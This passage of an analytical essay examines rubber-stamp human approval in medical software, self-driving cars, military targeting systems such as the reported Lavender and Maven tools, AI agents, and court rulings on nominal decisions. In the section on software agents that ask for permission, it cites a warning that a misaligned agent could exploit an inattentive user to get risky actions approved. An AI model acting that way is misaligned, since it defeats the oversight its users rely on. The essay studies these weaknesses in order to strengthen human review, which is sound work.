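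A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly for ordering the attacks. Under the Rome Statute, a result counts as intended if the person knows it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the first commander knows that civilians will be among the targets. The defence would answer that the commander wanted to attack only fighters and could not tell which of the 300 names were wrong. Many lawful attacks also carry a known risk of error, so a court would have to decide how high the known error rate must be before accepting it counts as intent. Because that line is hard to draw, convictions are unlikely except in extreme cases.

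Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is better suited to nominal approval. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians. The duty covers planners as well as the person who gives the final approval, so it applies to the officer who sets how long each review can take. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A Patriot crew that believes it has a minute to live cannot check much, but a headquarters planning to bomb a house that evening could spend an hour on the file, and a policy of allowing only seconds would need a strong justification.

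The United States and Israel are not parties to either treaty, though both accept that their forces must take feasible precautions. A breach of that duty makes the state responsible under international law but is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, so it may leave the victims with a claim that only another government can pursue.

To meet these duties, a commander needs to know how often the system is wrong where it is being used, how old its data are, and what the reviewers actually do in the time they have. Only the error rate is a fact about the software. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked the scattered tanks in a way that broke the law of war. A commander who knew that the drones would keep searching after the formation broke up would be in a much weaker position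 than one who had been told in instructions and training that they would turn back.

### Software that nominates targets

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select targets or attack targets a human has selected. A decision support system compiles a list of people or buildings, a person approves the entries, and an aircraft with no connection to the software drops the bomb. The system may fall outside the directive, which does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Even if the department treated the software as part of a weapon, little would change, because semi-autonomous weapons may draw potential targets to an operator's attention without needing the senior review.

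The best-known example is Israeli, so the American rules do not apply to it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its wide use after checking several hundred cases and finding it right about 90% of the time.

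Some of the officers said the review that followed took about 20 seconds per person and served mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond supplying a stamp of approval. The known errors included misidentifying people who shared a name or nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

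At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 90% of the whole list was correctly identified, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking each target's sex could have removed the women listed by mistake but none of the men. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so these figures are not a death count.

The army rejected the account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the relevant definitions under international law and the army's own directives.

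The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but less on the review. The army described what its rules require of analysts, while the officers described what they did under pressure to produce targets, and both descriptions could be true. Six anonymous sources cannot establish how every unit worked, and some may have wanted to shift blame to a machine. But the officer who said he had "zero added-value" was describing his own failure to check, which is not an obvious way to protect himself. Review times from the army's computers would settle much of the dispute, but only the army has them.

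If the officers are right, most of the deciding happened before the approval. Somebody set the score above which a person counted as a militant, somebody accepted an error rate of one in ten, and somebody decided that 20 seconds were enough. Each of these choices affected thousands of people, and the officers who made them knew, or could have found out, what they would lead to. The approving officers resemble Meera more than Colin if their superiors demanded that pace. But their excuse is weaker than hers, because they knew what a wrong approval would do and some knew how often the system erred.

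The US military has since relied on similar software on a large scale. Its main tool, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and helps staff find and manage targets. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that an American corps using Maven could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the reduction may come from automating routine work, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. But the larger staff also noticed problems as they worked, and the remaining 20 have to decide which of the software's outputs to check again.

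NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams work at once and staff may have prepared targets months earlier. In the first days of the war, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The reports do not establish that AI nominated the school. If it did, a reviewer who saw only the recommendation and the old data would have found that they matched, just as the housing clerk's file matched the merged records.

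Newer products do more than compile lists. Just Security cites Scale AI, a company that promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. A commander who receives three plans from such a system chooses among options it selected, based on evidence it gathered. According to the article, it is unclear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's classes.

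*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software chain, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would be a considerable gain, because the software would then have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and understandable controls. But the chain would still count as semi-autonomous, and so be exempt from the senior review, as long as a person approved each target, even if each approval took only 20 seconds. For the review to apply, the department would also have to specify what an operator must do to count as having selected a target.

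It could then test operators by adding known civilians to a practice target list and having the operators review it at the pace headquarters intends to use. Operators who check only whether a target is male would approve every civilian man on the list.

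## The three schemes compared, and where nominal approval breaks them

The software would keep its class even if every operator failed that test, because the class depends on who is supposed to select the targets. The medical categories and the driving levels have the same limitation, although the three schemes differ in almost every other way.

| | IMDRF categories | SAE levels | Directive 3000.09 |
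|---|---|---|---|
| What the classes rank | Severity of the patient's condition and the role of the software's information | Division of the driving task between person and system | Who selects targets after someone has activated the weapon |
| Unit of decision | A healthcare decision about a patient | A continuous task, for as long as one feature is on | The selection of a target or a specific group of targets |
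| Who assigns the class | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Defense Department |
| Declared or observed use | Declared, in the definition statement | Declared, as design intent | Mostly declared, as the intended mode of use |
| Legal effect | None by itself, but EU guidance builds on the categories | None by itself, and legislators draw their own lines | Binds US forces as internal policy and affects whether senior officials review the weapon |

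Nominal approval takes a different form depending on the unit of decision. A physician signs an order for one patient and an operator confirms one target, so each leaves a record that an investigator can examine. A driver signs nothing, and nominal approval in a car means sitting behind the wheel for an hour without paying attention, which leaves no trace unless a camera or the car's log recorded it.

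### Why the classes do not convert into one another

A regulator can't create a single scale for all AI by treating category IV, Level 4 and "autonomous" as equivalent, because systems in the same class of one scheme can differ in what the other schemes rank. Retinal software that refers patients to a specialist, with no clinician interpreting the images, is probably in category III because it diagnoses a serious but slow disease. The stroke program declared as an aid is also in category III, but there a physician is supposed to make the diagnosis. So the category doesn't show the human's role, which the driving levels describe.

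The driving levels don't measure how much harm a failure could cause. Level 4 can include both a feature that parks an empty car at walking pace and one that drives a 40-tonne lorry on a motorway.

The top classes also mean different things. Category IV can include software that only advises a physician, who then orders the drug, whereas a car at Level 4 or 5 needs no driver while the feature is on. Under the directive, a missile that flies to a building an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous, the class that gets the least scrutiny, even though a mistake could kill everyone inside.

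J3016 and the directive both divide work between a person and a machine, but they treat detection differently. Under J3016, a car whose system detects and responds to everything within its operating conditions is at least Level 3, and the person may look away. Under the directive, a weapon can detect, identify and draw attention to every potential target and still be semi-autonomous, provided an operator selects from what it has found.

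Scales for AI agents don't convert into one another either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on task performance, the AI's role and the user's role. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and does substantial work when a human calls on it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), the user is the consultant at level 3, where the agent runs the project and seeks the user's advice. A contract that promised "consultant-level autonomy" could refer to either arrangement.

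The success of the driving levels helps explain why people keep looking for a general scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 to show that graded levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. But cars all perform much the same task, while agents may do anything from drafting a letter to running a chemical plant. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, objects that scales modelled on driving often merge what a system can do with what it may do. Companies separate the two for their employees, who may be able to do a job and still need approval for it.

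### Five break points

A class can be correct by its own definition and still suggest the wrong decider. This happens under five conditions, which the table illustrates for each scheme.

| Break point | IMDRF categories | SAE levels | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without time or knowledge | Physician on the night shift follows the stroke program | Remote assistant confirms manoeuvres out of habit | Operator confirms each target within two seconds |
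| A filter decides what the person never sees | Patients below the prediabetes threshold | Car contacts a remote assistant only when it registers a problem | Software picks out the potential targets |
| A watcher has to catch rare failures | Clinician supervises software that acts by itself | Driver at Level 2 | Patriot crew |
| Use drifts from the declared purpose | Hospital treats an aid's output as the diagnosis | Driver treats Level 2 as Level 3 | Unit lets a semi-autonomous weapon select targets |
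| Upstream settings fix later outcomes | Score that triggers an alert | Delay before hard braking | Score that puts a person on a target list |

Approval without the time or knowledge to judge a decision undermines the military classes most, because a semi-autonomous weapon differs from an autonomous one only in that an operator selects the targets. The medical categories are less affected because they also depend on the severity of the patient's condition, which stays the same when the physician stops reading. The driving levels are affected least, since a driver mostly has to act rather than approve.

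General-purpose AI makes this problem worse by changing what the reviewer has to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review can work for a narrow tool that produces a score, because evaluators have measured the tool's accuracy and the reviewer only has to decide whether the score makes sense in a wider context. But when a language model summarises or assesses documents, it does analysis that the analyst would otherwise do. The paper calls it incoherent to expect to save time by automating that work and still have the safety of human judgment over it.

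Suppose an analyst receives a two-page summary of 300 witness statements. The analyst would have to read all 300 to find out whether the summary omits an alibi, and the software would then have saved no time. "Incoherent" is still too strong, because some errors are quick to find. The analyst could look up every quotation in the summary within minutes. Approval after such a check would give some assurance about what the summary contains, but almost none about what it leaves out.

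A patient whom medical software filters out misses a follow-up test. Being left out by targeting software makes a person safer, so the danger in war is missing evidence about the people on the list, such as a record that a phone has changed hands. An operator could study the file for an hour and still approve the wrong person. Drivers can notice some of what the software misses because they can see through the windscreen. A remote assistant can notice much less, and may never be told about a scene that the car misreads without detecting a problem.

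Level 2 and the operator-supervised class both depend on a watcher, who may get worse at the job as the machine gets better. Suppose a driving system fails 100 times in a million kilometres, and drivers who are used to intervening miss 10% of the failures, which causes 10 crashes. An improved version fails only 10 times over the same distance, but its drivers have stopped expecting trouble and miss half of the failures, which causes 5 crashes. Failures have fallen by 90%, but crashes have only halved, because the drivers prevented 90 crashes with the old version and 5 with the new one. J3016 classes both versions as Level 2 and gives the driver the same role in each. The medical categories have no separate role for a watcher.

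Drift affects the medical categories most, because they are based on the software's stated purpose. MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance* describes a draft under which a manufacturer could first market software to "inform" decisions, then use the evidence the software had collected to support a claim to "drive" or "diagnose". That helps a manufacturer that wants to claim more, but it doesn't cover a hospital that already treats the output as a diagnosis, because the hospital makes no claim about the product.

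The directive handles one kind of drift better because it requires approval before forces use a semi-autonomous weapon in an autonomous mode. But an operator who stops looking at the screen doesn't trigger that requirement, because the weapon's mode hasn't changed, just as a car's level doesn't change when its driver stops watching.

The benefits office shows the effect of upstream settings most clearly. Suppose the software scores 200,000 tenants a month and recommends stopping payments to the 1% who score above 90. A manager lowers the threshold to 85, and the share rises to 1.5%. The change sends another 1,000 tenants a month to clerks who have 72 seconds for each file. If the clerks reject 5% of these recommendations, 950 more tenants lose their payments. Each of their records names a clerk but not the manager who lowered the threshold.

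The directive comes closest to recognising such a manager, because choosing when and where to use a weapon counts as judgment over the use of force. J3016 divides the driving between a person and a system, and so leaves out the company that programmed a delay before hard braking. The medical scheme treats a threshold only as part of the software.

### Software agents that ask for permission

AI agents are a test of these break points outside the three fields. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it act without the user, so developers can set the same model to any of five levels. The table shows how one agent would handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

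| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user about direction and sources |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and turns to the user only for passwords, obstacles and consequential actions |
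| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

Users approve actions at both level 1 and level 4 of this scale. At level 1, where the user is an operator, an agent that proposes an action needs the user's approval to carry it out. At level 4, where the user is an approver, the agent needs approval for consequential steps in its own plan. The click may be identical, but the operator made the plan and knows what the step is for, while the approver may have seen the plan but had no part in making it. An operator's approval is therefore much more likely to be a real choice among options.

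Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4, and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved. They also give an example that weakens their own ranking. A level 5 agent that can earn money entirely by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

Nominal approval can weaken safety requirements based on the levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. A developer could then qualify for lighter controls by adding a prompt that users approve without thinking.

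A scale used by Choudhuri and colleagues in their survey of Microsoft developers has a similar weakness. At its third level, the AI's work takes effect only after the developer signs off, so the developer counts as deciding. At the fourth, the AI decides and the developer can veto. Choudhuri and colleagues call the step between these levels the *decision-making boundary*. They also warn that developers who hand over too much may end up approving work they no longer understand. The AI has then in effect crossed the boundary, even though the developer must still sign off.

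Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. Evaluators then allow more user involvement in each round until the agent succeeds often enough, and the involvement it needed determines its level. This improves on the three older schemes because it measures behaviour, but how much involvement the agent needs is different from how much control the user has. If the agent needs only permission to continue, it will pass as easily with a user who approves everything as with one who considers each request.

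*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how the other break points arise. It applied the five roles to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, using public documentation and some correspondence with developers, but did not test how the agents behaved.

| Type of agent | Typical levels |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while someone designs them | 1 to 2 |
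| Business agents, after deployment | Often 3 to 5 |

Most of the browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. This spares users trivial prompts, but if an agent misjudges a step as harmless, the user gets no chance to object. Feng and colleagues list reliably recognizing consequential actions as one of the unsolved problems of level 4.

A single product can also move between levels without the user noticing. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. This resembles drift, except that a single message from the user can cause it.

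HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, shows how upstream settings affect approval. A customer creates an agent by filling in a template, and its actions require approval by default. But agents that start automatically, for instance when a database entry changes, can run in the background without approval. The person who sets up such a workflow makes one choice that may govern thousands of later actions. As with a standing approval for a coding agent, that person may have had time to think about the choice. But both parties lack relevant knowledge, since the customer can't inspect the underlying model and HubSpot can't anticipate every use.

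Supervision is weak in some of these products too. Of the 30 agents, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, so their users may lack even the off-switch that an observer has at level 5.

More frequent checks help only if they are real. Li and colleagues divide a long task into units and assume that each is correct with a probability of at least p, provided the earlier ones were. They space the checks so that the chance of an error-free stretch between two checks does not fall below a target τ. The longest permissible stretch is

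L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives a check after every 13 units, or eight checks in a task of 100 units. If each check corrects an existing error with probability q, the risk that at least one of k checks leaves an error uncorrected is at most

1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L)q]^k.

The limit is 3.8% with q = 0.99 and more than 99% with q = 0.05, which is roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers still rejected after 50 prompts. The comparison is rough because the testers were judging planted commands, not ordinary errors. But both calculations use the same schedule of approvals, so a rule that only sets how often a person must approve could produce either result.

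The framework from Zheng and colleagues handles upstream decisions better. It rates an agent's capability separately from the autonomy an organisation allows it, and describes what tends to go wrong at each level of autonomy. Failures are usually unwanted actions when people supervise the agent, but come mostly from badly designed goals and limits when that is all people set. At the highest level, the organisation that delegated its authority is accountable. As people become less involved in individual cases, the framework focuses more on those who wrote the goals and policies.

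Its supervised level is less convincing. It requires an action to have human approval, be reversible or come with some way to limit the damage, but these safeguards are not interchangeable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. Approving the deletion of a database that has no backup doesn't make the data recoverable, and approving it without reading the request doesn't protect the data either.

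### Who stood between the system and the harm

Autonomy classes describe systems before anything goes wrong, whereas *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm. The study collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. It mainly examined whether companies had warned investors about that type of risk, and found that for half of the incidents they never did.

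The study's codebook also records who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. Its four levels, adapted from the OECD, are human in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and *human support*. *Human support* applies when a person performed the act and the system was only a tool. If the sources do not show who was involved, the label is *unknown*.

The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case, so an account suspension that follows automatically from a score is out of the loop. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, applied the codebook to every incident and had to quote the words that supported each label.

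The paper doesn't report how many incidents fell at each of these levels, although the codebook provides for the labels in the published dataset. The totals it does report show where the harm arose:

| Where the harm first arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the system's own outputs or behaviour | 1,107 | 58% |
| In people's interaction with the system | 472 | 25% |
| In wider systems, such as labour markets | 315 | 17% |

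These add up to 1,894 because the analysis leaves out seven incidents whose risk type was no longer disclosed by companies. The 472 include working systems that somebody turned against other people, such as a chatbot that hackers tricked into handing over Instagram accounts. They are not cases with a human in the loop. The tenant's loss of payments would belong among the 1,107 because it began with a wrong output about that tenant, even though a clerk approved the output.

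Totals for the loop positions would be useful, but they wouldn't show how often approval was nominal. Ruth, Colin and Meera each approved cases individually, so the codebook would put all three in the loop. A news report about a harmful decision rarely includes how long the reviewer had or whether they opened the file. The databases also leave out errors that reviewers caught, because they contain only harm that occurred, so researchers could count the incidents in which approval failed but couldn't calculate how often it works.

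The codebook is better suited to finding drift, because the coder has to judge whether the use that led to the harm matched the provider's purpose or was misuse by the deployer, a user or a third party. A hospital that treated the stroke program's output as the diagnosis could count as misusing it. The paper reports no totals for this label either.

### Safety duties and blame

Defenders of the three schemes can reply that nobody designed them to assign blame. In *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, Patel (2014), who chaired the IMDRF working group, listed among the group's goals a common understanding of medical software and its general risks, and controls to minimise those risks that regulators would then incorporate into their own rules. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* similarly presents the categories as a way for manufacturers and regulators to identify risks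 more clearly. J3016 expressly sets no legal norms, and the directive's classes mainly determine how much review a weapon needs.

The schemes don't blame anyone, which is a good answer to the charge that they blame the wrong person. People make that mistake themselves when they infer who is responsible from the class. Regulators also have to start with declared use, because they act before a product goes on sale.

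The defence is much weaker where a human's involvement reduces the safety duties. The stroke program falls a category lower if a physician is supposed to make the diagnosis, and a weapon avoids the senior review if an operator is supposed to select its targets. The lighter treatment makes sense only if these people catch errors. If their approval is nominal, the product has received less scrutiny because of a safeguard that doesn't exist. That is a failure of safety regulation, whoever is to blame for the harm. The criticism doesn't apply to J3016, which imposes no duties that a lower level could reduce.

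Regulators could keep classifying products by declared use but make any reduction in category for human review provisional. A manufacturer might get category III for the stroke program at first, and keep it only if tests with planted errors showed that physicians caught most of the program's mistakes. The draft guidance that MobiHealthNews describes would already let evidence from use support broader claims, so regulators could use the same kind of evidence to require stricter controls. But a manufacturer could lose its category because a single hospital had cut its night staff. Restricting the program's use at that hospital would be fairer than changing the category.

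More accurate classes might still do little for accountability. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that in recorded AI incidents, having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system led to few formal responses or none. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, prompted the greatest demand for a response and for legislation. According to the paper, these patterns may not hold for all AI incidents. Deepfakes may also attract legislators' attention partly because the harm is easy to understand.

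## How courts and regulators look behind a signature

A tenant who loses payments through a decision that someone approved in name only can ask a court or regulator to examine who actually made it. Long before anyone used AI, judges ruled on cases in which officials had signed what their staff wrote, and those rulings still affect what Meera's tenant could prove.

### The official who must consider the evidence

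In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first, and the agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the one who decides must hear. Subordinates could collect and analyse the testimony without the Secretary present, but whoever reaches the findings "must consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". The Court repeated this requirement in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), when the case came back.

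By then the Secretary had testified about what he did. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, which would take about 46 eight-hour days to read at two minutes a page. He said of the record that he "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He also read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and spoke to officials at the Bureau of Animal Industry, who had conducted the government's side of the case and written 180 findings for him to adopt. He changed a few rates and signed. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the bureau.

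The Secretary did much more than Colin, but the Court still struck down the order, mainly because the agencies had never seen the proposed findings and so could not contest them. It assumed that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough, and said courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given a proper hearing. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court put more weight on the Secretary's own conduct, saying he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence. A disclosure requirement is much easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether a party received a document.

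The Secretary then set new rates for the disputed period, and the agencies challenged them when the same case returned to the trial court. That court let the agencies question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this. It reasoned that judges could not be examined in this way and that administrators deserved the same respect. The Court presumed that administrators were "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it recognised exceptions, including for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

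If everyone who lost a case could question the official who decided it, officials would have little time for other cases and might stop discussing their doubts with colleagues. But restricting such questioning makes it hard to prove that an approval was nominal. Although the official has a duty to consider the evidence, the people affected usually can't ask whether the official did so.

Computer logs could help because they record conduct instead of thoughts. A log showing that Colin closed a file after three seconds doesn't reveal his reasoning, and a court could read it without calling him as a witness. The *Morgan* rulings came decades before such logs, so they don't settle whether a court should order an agency to produce the logs.

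### A biased report and an honest signature

Under American employment law, courts can look behind a signature without questioning the signer's honesty. Vincent Staub worked as a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois and served in the Army Reserve. *Opinion recap* (Denniston, 2011) describes his claim that his supervisors, hostile to his military service, invented special rules for him and then reported him for breaking them. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, whom Staub didn't accuse of bias, considered the supervisors' accusation, looked through his personnel file and fired him.

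A jury awarded him $57,640, according to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court upholds cat's paw liability* (2011). An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Under its rule, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intending to bring about a dismissal or other penalty, and the act is a proximate cause of such a penalty. Proximate cause requires that the link between an act and its result not be too remote.

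Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The hospital argued that Buck's own investigation had broken the link between the supervisors' bias and the dismissal. The Court disagreed, although Denniston notes that Justices Alito and Thomas would have let an investigation by the final decision-maker remove liability. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Supreme Court's "Cat's Paw" Decision Reaffirms Importance of Thorough Workplace Investigations*, an investigation protects the employer only if it establishes that the dismissal was justified independently of the biased recommendation. If the investigator takes the recommendation into account without establishing this, the recommendation remains a cause of the dismissal.

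A useful test for people who review software's recommendations is therefore whether they could justify the outcome without citing the recommendation. Ruth could, by pointing to the four-month absence and the tenant's letter, which gave no sign of a return. Colin had no other evidence, so he would fail. The clerk whose file contained another person's records might pass, since those records supported the recommendation. But the records came from the same system, and an investigation is independent only if its evidence comes from elsewhere.

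The *Staub* rule requires a person with a hostile motive and an intention, so it doesn't apply directly to software. A program that scores reservists lower because past managers did so has neither. Staub's lawyers could point to the supervisors, but an applicant rejected by such a program would have to find a hostile designer or manager, or rely on a law that prohibits discriminatory effects regardless of intent.

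### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), it was the tax office that wanted to look behind the signature. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano typed some details into a program that produced letters from templates, then sent the resulting letter without reading it. According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest.

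Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had made a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in 2014 and could not decide it again. About A$318,000 depended on whether the letter was a decision.

All three appeal judges thought Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but two of them still ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that this result might seem unfair, but expected such a mismatch to be rare.

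Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" when computers make more and more decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices, and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. An agency should not be able to disown such a letter because the officer had meant something else.

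The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018) called the debate about what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

Kerr's approach suits nominal approval better. If only a considered conclusion counted as a decision, a benefits office could grant payments that Colin had approved without reading, then withdraw them because nobody had decided anything. The majority's reasoning doesn't quite lead to that result, since Colin meant to approve what he signed, while Celantano meant to send a different letter. But a rule that protects people from empty review shouldn't let an agency benefit from its own failure to review. A court can treat the unread approval as a decision that binds the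 agency and still find that the agency made it unlawfully.

The majority's test also creates a problem for decisions made without any human involvement. Legislators can avoid it by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act does.

### A credit score as a decision

European data protection law addresses the opposite concern, that an organisation will present a machine's decision as a human one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The word "solely" could be read as excluding any decision that received a single human approval. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first interpreted the article in December 2023, according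 to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

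The CJEU reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect a person. The word is therefore broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
3. SCHUFA calculates that probability automatically, and nobody disputed that this is profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
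4. The lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant.
5. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

In the third step, the CJEU looked for automation at SCHUFA, where no human assessed OQ, and considered the bank's behaviour only to measure the score's effect. It therefore didn't have to determine whether anyone at the bank had properly reviewed her application. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22.

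The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of its logic, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally doesn't have the information. The two companies could divide the work so that nobody had to explain the result, which the CJEU called a risk of circumventing Article 22.

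If a score is a decision, the law prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the agency relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The German court doubted whether German law authorised SCHUFA to create scores, since the relevant provision covered only their use.

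The "draws strongly" test has no numerical threshold. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may be signing refusals unread or agreeing with the scores after a proper review. Neither the test nor the override rate distinguishes between the two. The test is reasonable for deciding who has to explain a score, because the applicant needs the explanation either way, but it doesn't justify blaming the staff.

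Under the test, whether a score counts as a decision also depends on how the customer uses it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only evidence at another. To stay within the law, a credit agency therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores, or prepare to follow the rules on decisions for every score. A hospital can likewise treat a diagnostic aid's output as the diagnosis without the manufacturer's knowledge.

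### Later rulings on reliance and explanation

In SCHUFA, the CJEU did not decide what happens when one organisation both runs the software and employs the reviewer, as the benefits office does. Its argument about circumvention concerned three parties, whereas a tenant can ask the office itself for an explanation. An Austrian case suggests that the reliance test can still apply. Austria's public employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a lower court lifted the ban because human advisers would have the final say. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside, holding that the advisers' formal authority was not enough and that the lower court had to establish how far the score would determine their decisions.

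In February 2025, the CJEU also ruled on what the explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome would be one acceptable way to meet the requirement. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

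This kind of explanation would have exposed the merged records quickly. If the benefits office had told the tenant that the payments would have continued without a second address on file, the tenant could have replied that the address belonged to someone else. People can sometimes catch errors about their own lives that even an attentive reviewer would miss.

### Uber's risk team

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human review. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems detected signs of fraud. The drivers demanded an explanation of what they regarded as automated decisions. Uber replied that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

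The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to provide information about how it had made them.

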